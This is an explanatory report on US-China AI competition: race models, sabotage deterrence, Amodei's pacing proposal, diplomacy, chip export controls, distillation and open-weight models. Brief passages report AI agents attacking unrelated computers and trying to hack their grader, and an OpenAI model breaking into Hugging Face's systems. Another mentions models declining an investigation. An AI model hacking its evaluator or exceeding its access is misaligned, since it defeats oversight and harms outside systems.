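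Whether information is dangerous therefore depends partly on which contest it concerns. In markets and most military systems, a small lead decides little, so openness probably helps. The 2013 result is most worrying for a race to a decisive capability, but that is also the contest least certain to exist.

### What this implies for spying

An intelligence agency's reports on a rival's AI may change how carefully its own government behaves. A report that the rival is years behind should encourage caution, while a report that it is only three months behind could discourage it. A mistaken report would have the same effect as a true one. American officials who believed in the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, acted no more cautiously than they would have if the gap had been real.

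The models above don't quite describe spying. When both teams in the models know everything, each also knows that the other does, but a spy's report is secret and informs only one side. If the CIA learned that Chinese laboratories were far behind, Washington could slow down without losing its lead, but developers in Beijing might go on cutting corners because they thought the race was close. Both sides can read a published estimate, like those from CAISI or Epoch AI.

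What agencies look for also matters. Armstrong and his colleagues studied knowledge of capabilities, but not what happens if teams can observe one another's precautions. In the worked example, knowing about the other state's precautions is clearly useful when C is between 50 and 65, because each state will then hold back only if it expects the other to. The Cold War superpowers relied on spying to check each other's restraint, and in their 1972 arms agreements they agreed not to interfere with the satellites used for this.

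Spying on a rival's conduct, such as whether it is testing its models or has delayed a training run, therefore looks safer than spying on its capability. In practice, the same intercepted email may reveal both. Stealing a model, rather than information about it, can also turn a long lead into a close race.

Racing also makes this information harder to get. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race encourages secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. A government that wants to be able to check its rival's restraint later therefore has a reason not to push the rival's laboratories into secrecy now.

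### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to keep an AI race in check even if states don't trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argued that states will sabotage any rival that gets too close to dominance, and that fear of sabotage should deter them all from seeking it. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

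The argument needs five premises, and each is open to objections:

1. *A bid for superintelligence threatens other states' survival.* The winner could disarm its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. But a rival's leaders have to believe this before they will take big risks to prevent it. China's leaders mostly write about AI as a technology for factories and public services.
2. *Rivals would notice the bid in time.* Large training runs need enormous data centres, and laboratories employ thousands of people whom spies could recruit. But satellites can't see what a data centre is computing, and a breakthrough in method might need no new building.
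3. *Rivals could stop it.* They could corrupt a training run by hacking or, in the last resort, bomb the data centre. Sabotage often only buys time, however. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran went on enriching uranium. A laboratory can keep copies of a model in several places.
4. *The threat is believable.* An open attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power, which few governments would risk. Secret sabotage is more plausible but deters less, because the victim may think its training run simply failed.
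5. *Both sides know where the line is.* A nuclear launch is an unmistakable event. AI improves a little every month, so any particular moment may look too early to attack, until suddenly it is too late. A state that fears missing the moment has a reason to strike early.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that deterrence does not need certainty, and the worked example supports them. Accidents aside, if sabotage has a 50% chance of reducing a lone racer's gain from 10 to nothing, the average gain from racing is 5, no more than from mutual restraint. They also claim to be describing what states would do anyway, and they advise making it less dangerous, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities.

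The missing line seems the most serious problem. More inspections and clearer signals would help, but governments that could agree on these might also be able to agree on limits directly. The idea is still under discussion. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also outlined that year how threats of sabotage might support US-China cooperation.

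### Amodei's case for global pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers an agreement, though he wants the United States to negotiate it from strength. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he has since changed his mind.

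AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation. In one incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable enough to take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

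His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the reasoning behind the global step:

1. A meaningful slowdown will eventually need both Washington and Beijing.
2. American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance.
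3. The United States should therefore widen its lead over the next three to five years. It should restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, and stop smuggling, the theft of models and unauthorised distillation.
4. With a larger lead, both sides would have more room to negotiate limits.
5. They should start with narrow deals, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, and tests of powerful models before release. Later they might agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself.

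Amodei considers a complete global pause unlikely, because compliance would be so hard to check.

Many people who build AI share his view of the incentives. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

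On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, asking Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic had delayed its own next training run by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial", since American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 90-day wait would equal the entire American lead by Raschka's lower estimate of about three months. It would probably shorten the lead by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

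### The critics

Trump rejected the slowdown the day after Amodei proposed it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with him. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), though Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the criticism to the commerce ministry. The newspaper accused Amodei of using safety as an excuse to contain Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

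Amodei did ask for tighter chip controls and a bigger lead, so the complaint has some basis. It also points to the weakest step in his argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming US advantage and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one.

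History gives little reason to expect a big lead to produce agreements. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. Serious talks on limiting missiles began only in 1969, when the Soviets had roughly caught up in numbers. Amodei could answer that Washington can offer to relax chip controls, which it could not do with its atomic monopoly in 1946. But the offer would work only if Beijing believed that Washington would lift the controls in return for restraint.

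Sinha, a public policy professional, makes a related point in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. He uses a race model from researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on risks from technology. It has four factors: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. The players can end up in four situations:

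- *Safe Harmony*: both pause.
- *Preemption*: both race.
- *Trust*: both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

Sinha thinks Amodei assumes Subversion and tries to prevent it by cutting off chips. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard decides a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought. Likewise, in the worked example, the state that puts C at 40 stops racing against a restrained rival once it raises its estimate above 50. By that logic, Amodei should put less effort into export controls and more into sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing, an idea that Sinha says gets one sentence in the essay.

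Sinha also objects that compliance would be hard to check. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improvement to SALT, the Cold War talks that led to limits on missiles. But satellites can count missiles, while a data centre where a model is training its successor looks just like one where a model is answering users' questions. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. A first AI agreement may likewise have to cover only what outsiders can see, such as the number of chips at a site.

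Evaluators inside the laboratories could see more, but they would need access in both China and California, and neither government has offered the other anything like that. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews other methods and sketches a scenario for combining them that begins after a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to change minds. A disaster that raises C would make agreement easier, but governments can't count on a small disaster happening before a large one.

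Some American critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In his second essay, Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports pacing and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also points out that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself.

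### What the US-China talks have produced

The two governments have agreed on several things since 2024, but none of them limits how fast either side develops AI.

In November 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes. Their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026 and again during a state visit to Washington in September, when they established an AI dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" instead of AI.

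A channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful if, for example, American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without being told to. Washington would then need to convince Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investor, says much depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call. A stolen model, a hacked power grid and a market crash might all count, and different officials would have to deal with each.

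Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should be launched without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is potentially broader than the nuclear understanding of 2024. But "major" and "involved" are both vague, and even a person who approves a thousand targets in a day would count as involved. The Chinese account is more general. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

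Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. The progress so far fits the worked example fairly well. The governments have found agreements that make accidents less likely or less harmful and that neither has much reason to break, but a state could gain by cheating on an agreement to slow down.

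The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their dialogue to discuss pacing frontier AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, which partly supports Amodei's view of leads. The two countries' leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

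### Allies between abandonment and entrapment

Canada, Australia and Japan can decide how closely to tie themselves to the United States, but not whether it races. Glenn Snyder described the risks of that choice in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). An ally fears both *abandonment*, in which its partner fails to help when it matters, and *entrapment*, in which its partner drags it into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A government that backs its partner on everything is a valuable ally, but has little say over which conflicts it joins. It can stay out of them by keeping its distance, but may then get no help when it needs it.

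In AI, abandonment can mean losing access to American models or chips, as in June 2026, when Washington used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Entrapment can mean joining restrictions on China and losing trade as a result. South Korea faced similarly costly retaliation in 2017, when China punished its companies after Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system. The White House has also threatened to penalise allies that sell China what the United States withholds, so Washington may punish an ally that tries to avoid entrapment.

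Snyder thought a state's choice depends largely on how much it needs its partner. Britain and Australia, which rely heavily on American intelligence and weapons, have signed up to Pax Silica. Canada is just as dependent, but has joined the European supercomputer programme and signed the Paris Declaration. That looks like insurance against abandonment, although Canada may also have joined the programme to use the computers.

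A further difficulty in Snyder's argument is that whatever reassures an ally can also alarm the adversary. When ten governments promise to keep sensitive technology from "hostile actors", Washington's partners may feel safer, but Chen Yixin can cite the promise as another case of countries forming alliances against China. Beijing then has more reason to build its own chips and avoid relying on foreign ones.

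A serious AI accident would also be a kind of entrapment, because allies would suffer some of the harm from a risk that American companies and officials had chosen to take. Even loyal allies therefore have an interest in slowing both sides down, which might explain why Britain and Canada signed a declaration on AI safety that the United States did not.

### Why middle powers hedge

*Hedging* means keeping useful ties with both rivals so that a country is not ruined if it has misjudged either of them. Like other forms of insurance, it requires giving something up even when nothing goes wrong. India, the UAE and Kazakhstan hedge by joining groups on both sides. A government might also buy American chips and run Chinese open-weight models on them.

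Hedging makes most sense for a state that doesn't know which side will win, can't affect the result much, and would lose a lot by backing the wrong one. Most countries are in this position on AI. They also have bargaining power as long as both rivals want them as customers, because each rival has to offer something to keep them from moving closer to the other.

Hedging stops working if the rivals force a choice. The more American and Chinese leaders believe the AI race will be decisive, the less willing they will be to let their customers work closely with the other side. The Emirati company G42 gave up Chinese hardware for this reason. A hedging state may also get only second-best access, since neither side fully trusts it with the most sensitive technology.

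Middle powers have reasons to dislike both an AI race and the proposed ways of managing one. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that other countries could lose influence over AI's rules if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a contest between themselves. Sinha adds that every tool for slowing China would also slow a country in third place, which is where he puts India. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's plan to begin with a closed group of democracies. A bioweapon or an AI that escapes control would threaten people outside the group just as much, and the excluded states would have less reason to accept the group's rules or inspections.

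The Korea Times suggests that middle powers pool their resources. By its figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have about two thirds as much AI computing capacity as China, half of it in the European Union. That could be enough to train respectable models and test those built by others, but the countries would first have to agree on where to put the computers and who can use them.

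## Chip controls and open models as instruments of competition

The United States tries to slow Chinese AI by restricting the chips its developers can use, while Chinese companies win users by giving their models away. Andrew Lohn (2026), testifying to a commission that advises Congress on China, said the two countries are in different races. American companies want the most capable AI whatever it costs, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for many uses.

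Chip controls and open models affect each other. A company without enough chips to serve its customers has an extra reason to let others run its models, and cheap Chinese models take revenue from the American companies whose lead Washington wants to protect.

### What needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the chip controls through two kinds of rule. The first restricts sales to particular companies. Huawei, for example, has been on the Entity List since 2019, so suppliers need a licence to sell it many American goods. The second requires a licence to sell chips above a certain performance to certain countries, whoever the buyer is. Both kinds also apply outside the United States. In 2020 BIS extended its rules to any company that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. It later did the same for advanced chips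 in general, so a Taiwanese factory may also need American permission.

A licence requirement is not a ban. BIS can judge each application on its merits, or it can start from refusal, which lawyers call a presumption of denial. It has changed both the performance thresholds and the way it treats applications several times since 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers the changes up to September 2025:

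- *October 2022.* BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, partly because of how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions, the A800 and H800, in China. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.
- *October 2023.* BIS switched to *total processing performance* (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000. The A800 and H800 were now over the limit, so Nvidia designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, useful for running a finished model.
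- *2024.* BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make AI chips of their own.
- *January 2025.* The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for most of the world.
- *May to August 2025.* The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It had also begun to require licences for the H20, then approved sales on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds.

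The Diffusion Rule came closer than any other policy to dividing the world into camps. It exempted 18 allies, including all four of America's Five Eyes partners and no BRICS member. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), all other countries, including India, Brazil and the UAE, would have had a default national allowance of 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100s.

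In January 2026 BIS instead loosened its policy on exporting better chips to China. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American customers, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

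The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, which BIS restricted in 2022, but more memory, so the controls on sales to China have become looser in absolute terms. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still exceed the new limit, and Chinese customers remain at least a generation behind.

### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still use one over the internet. In 2023 BIS banned unlicensed exports of the chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether that included a data centre that rented computing time to a Chinese customer. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's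 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

BIS began to close this route in May 2026 by issuing guidance that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries need a licence anywhere outside the United States, according to Quartz (2026). But it let genuine data centre operators continue until further notice, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted.

The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, goes further. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works:

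1. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million TPP. The restricted companies are those whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran.
2. Data centres that share their workloads count as one.
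3. The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre full of American chips takes on a large Chinese customer, its operator needs permission.
4. Suppliers must check who owns the data centre's customers. If the operator can't or won't tell them, they have to resolve the question before they ship.
5. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case.

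The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. In 2024, DeepSeek was already training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the limit. The only notable exemption is for systems that just recommend products or content, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

The limit is likely to restrict training more than everyday use. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together, whereas a company answering customers' questions could spread the work over several small, unconnected data centres. Intermediaries also weaken the limit, because a supplier may not know that a Singaporean customer is reselling to Beijing.

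The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed one. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

### Distillation

Chinese developers also use the answers of American models to train their own. In a process called distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, stores the answers, and trains a "student" model to respond in the same way. The student gains some of the teacher's skill without the cost of the original research. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when a competitor distils a company's model in violation of its terms of use.

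Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has also accused people associated with Moonshot of distillation. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from architectural changes. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot, but the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA also warned in September of large-scale efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

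The American response has mostly come from the companies, which look for suspicious patterns of use, block accounts and share their findings with one another. In Congress, a bill proposed by Representative Bill Huizenga in April 2026 would direct the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and consider putting them on the trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

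Protecting some strong models from distillation does little to stop it if developers can switch to less protected ones. Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times, that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

### What the restrictions have done so far

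The same Reuters report provides the best evidence that the restrictions hurt. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Kimi K4 might then be released around mid-2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre and is looking for compute in Europe.

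Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One source partly blamed the American safeguards against distillation and said the remote-access rule could push the release into 2027.

These forecasts come from anonymous insiders, and Moonshot's is for a complete cut-off, which the rule does not impose. The rule also can't explain much of Z.ai's original delay, because the rule took effect in the month the model was due. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests telling the two causes apart by which models are delayed. Blocking distillation should delay updates to existing models first, because distillation helps mainly in post-training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. A compute shortage should delay new flagships, which need a long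 initial training run.

Smuggling offsets some of the effect of the chip controls. About $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China between April and July 2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. At a plausible $35,000 each, that would be fewer than 30,000 chips. More recently, Nvidia's powerful B300 chips were found in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Renting chips abroad was probably the larger gap in the controls, because it appeared to be lawful and companies did not have to hide it.

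Chipmaking machines have also reached China despite export controls. In February 2026, the American manufacturer Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for sending equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea, according to BIS (2026). The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the maximum the law allows.

Replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones has been difficult. In 2025 Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for running the finished model, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. By December 2026 both DeepSeek and Z.ai were working with Huawei on systems built around Ascend. Paul Triolo, a consultant,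 told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

The chip shortage has also encouraged developers to use computing power more efficiently. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times its size.

### Do controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

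Supporters of the controls can point out that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and that Moonshot's insiders do not expect Chinese suppliers to make up the shortfall. On this view, American companies train larger models while the shortage lasts.

The opposing argument is that the controls give Huawei a captive market. Without them, Chinese developers would buy Nvidia's better chips, and Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for improvements and help it fix its software. Nvidia, which would benefit from looser rules, makes a version of this argument when it asks for them, saying that sales keep China dependent on American hardware. Tighter rules would suit the American AI laboratories, which might well like them, as Albergotti (2026) observes in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*.

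Beijing's behaviour weakens Nvidia's case. In 2014, long before the chip controls, China announced a plan to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese officials told companies to avoid the chip. Because Beijing turns down American chips even when it can get them, offering more will not keep China dependent on them.

Still, the two claims are compatible. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, and China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The disagreement is really about whether the lost years cost China more than the captive market gives it. Several kinds of evidence would help to settle this:

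- *Models trained entirely on Chinese chips.* Chan calls their performance "the real benchmark". If one comes within a few months of the American frontier in 2027 or 2028, the self-reliance argument looks much stronger.
- *Huawei's growth relative to Nvidia's.* To close a 25-fold gap in five years, Huawei would have to multiply its output by about 1.9 times as much as Nvidia does, every year. Impressive growth that merely matches Nvidia's would leave the gap where it is.
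- *What buyers do when they have a choice.* If Chinese developers take the H200 in large numbers whenever both governments permit it, shortage is what keeps them on Ascend. If they stay with Huawei anyway, the controls may have created a lasting competitor.
- *Differences between developers.* Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than most of their Chinese rivals, which mix Nvidia and domestic hardware. If the controls bite, Moonshot's flagships should slip by more than DeepSeek's after February 2027, when the grace period for data centres ends.

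The comparison between developers will produce results soonest, though the crackdown on distillation will make them harder to interpret. None of this evidence can show directly what Huawei would have achieved without the controls, so some of the disagreement will probably remain.

### Why a country that is behind gives its models away

A company with the third-best model gives up less by publishing its weights than the company with the best model, which can charge much more for access. Chinese developers also have particular reasons to publish theirs.

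Chinese AI companies are short of chips to serve customers. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, so many people used it that the company had to apologise for the model's slowness. If the weights are public, an American host with plenty of Nvidia chips can run the model instead. Weights also cross borders without an export licence, so American controls on hardware don't stop them.

Open weights also put pressure on the leader's prices. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer the same open model, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. American companies were due to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and computing power, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026). They need to charge enough to earn that back,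 so a rival that gives away a model that is nearly as good can damage their finances without taking the lead.

*Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption may help developers improve their models, which attracts more users. By then Alibaba's Qwen was the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Even close American allies build on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government funding and was Japan's largest model at its launch, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

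It is less clear how much power this gives Beijing. China cannot withdraw a model that a Japanese company has already downloaded, but it could restrict access to the next version. Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that China's generosity with its models was always temporary. The closer Chinese companies come to the frontier, the more they could earn by keeping their best models closed.

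### Chinese models in American companies

In August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, by Rogin and Frankel, gives a similar figure for Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter traffic, nearly three times their share in January.

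OpenRouter is a poor sample of the economy, because its customers are developers who shop around for cheap models. Its traffic data also count tokens rather than spending, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If that were the typical difference, a 60% share of tokens for Chinese models would be only about 5% of spending. On the other hand, the data leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines.

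Other evidence suggests use is widespread. Nearly half the founders who answered a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, though not all of those models would be Chinese.

Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report on the subject on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They examined three companies:

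- *Airbnb* uses Alibaba's models in customer support. It has said that most of its AI activity runs on American models.
- *Anysphere*, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own flagship model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.
- *DoorDash*, a delivery company, has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The chairs warned of growing dependence and of hidden functions that ordinary security tests might miss, but they did not show that a Chinese model had caused a cyber attack or leak at any of the three. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system could have a flaw that is hard to detect. The Manhattan Institute cites firmer evidence from independent tests, in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to persuade to break their safety rules, and several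 wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

The chairs made 12 recommendations, none of which is yet law. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a national programme for American open-weight models, with public compute, government purchases and lawful access to American frontier models for training. The chairs accuse Chinese developers of training on those frontier models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably object to giving American developers such access.

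A general ban would be harder. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports Chan's warning that a ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, because the models are freely available online. A ban would also deprive American companies of useful models. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face staff investigated with a Chinese open-weight model after other providers' models had blocked the work.

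The programme of American models looks like the more promising half of the report. Companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap and adaptable, and they will want the same from a replacement.

### How the controls divide BRICS

American chip policy does not treat BRICS as a unit. It treats the members whose position is clearest as follows:

| BRICS member | Access to advanced American chips in late 2026 |
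|---|---|
| China | Case-by-case review up to about the level of the H200; presumption of denial above it |
| Russia, Iran | Presumption of denial |
| Brazil, Indonesia | Licence required since 19 November, with case-by-case review |
| India | No licence required because of the destination |
| UAE | No licence required for the government and approved companies |

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the group of favoured countries that India had joined in 2018. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with Washington and its promise to prevent the misuse of American technology. The UAE also promised to match its investments in AI infrastructure at home with investments in the United States.

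India and the UAE are partners only as long as they help enforce the restrictions on other countries. A data centre in Mumbai or Abu Dhabi, like any other, needs a licence to rent more than the equivalent of 750 H100s to a Chinese company. The Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

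BIS put Brazil and Indonesia on the new list because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users. Their role in founding China's World AI Cooperation Organisation is probably not the reason, since Singapore is also listed and had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States the day before BIS released the rule. Suppliers can still send chips to all five listed countries without a licence if the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports each month. A Brazilian company that wants its own Nvidia chips therefore faces more paperwork than Microsoft does in Brazil.

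Chinese open-weight models are available to all these countries on the same terms. Brazilian engineers can download Kimi without US permission, but they will need a US licence to buy new Nvidia chips to run it on.

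## What intelligence agencies and their alliance do for AI development

The Five Eyes countries jointly warn the public about AI and publish advice on using it securely. Direct support for building frontier AI, such as money, contracts or computing power, comes from individual governments or companies. There is no public evidence that the five countries have jointly trained a frontier model or paid anyone else to train one.

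An intelligence agency could help AI development by investing in companies, buying their products, testing models, protecting laboratories from spies, issuing warnings and guidance, or sharing data and computing power.

| Role | All five countries together | One, two or three of them |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | No evidence | United States and UK, through separate funds |
| Customer | No evidence | Mainly the United States |
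| Tester | No evidence | United States and UK, sometimes together |
| Protector against espionage | Advice to companies | Investigations and prosecutions, by each state |
| Issuer of warnings and guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Sharer of data or computing | Signals intelligence, but no known AI programme | Submarine-hunting software, by the three AUKUS countries |

The lack of public evidence of joint work on AI is less conclusive for intelligence agencies than it would be for a trade ministry. The partners kept the pact itself secret for decades, so they could be hiding such work too. A frontier model would be harder to hide, though, because it would need a huge data centre full of scarce chips, and outside analysts track both.

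### Warnings and guidance

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies warned business leaders that frontier AI would soon transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months". The official text, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), has six signatures because two Americans signed it, one for the NSA and one for CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. Some press reports wrongly attributed the statement to the Five Eyes oversight council, a separate body in which the countries' intelligence watchdogs exchange views.

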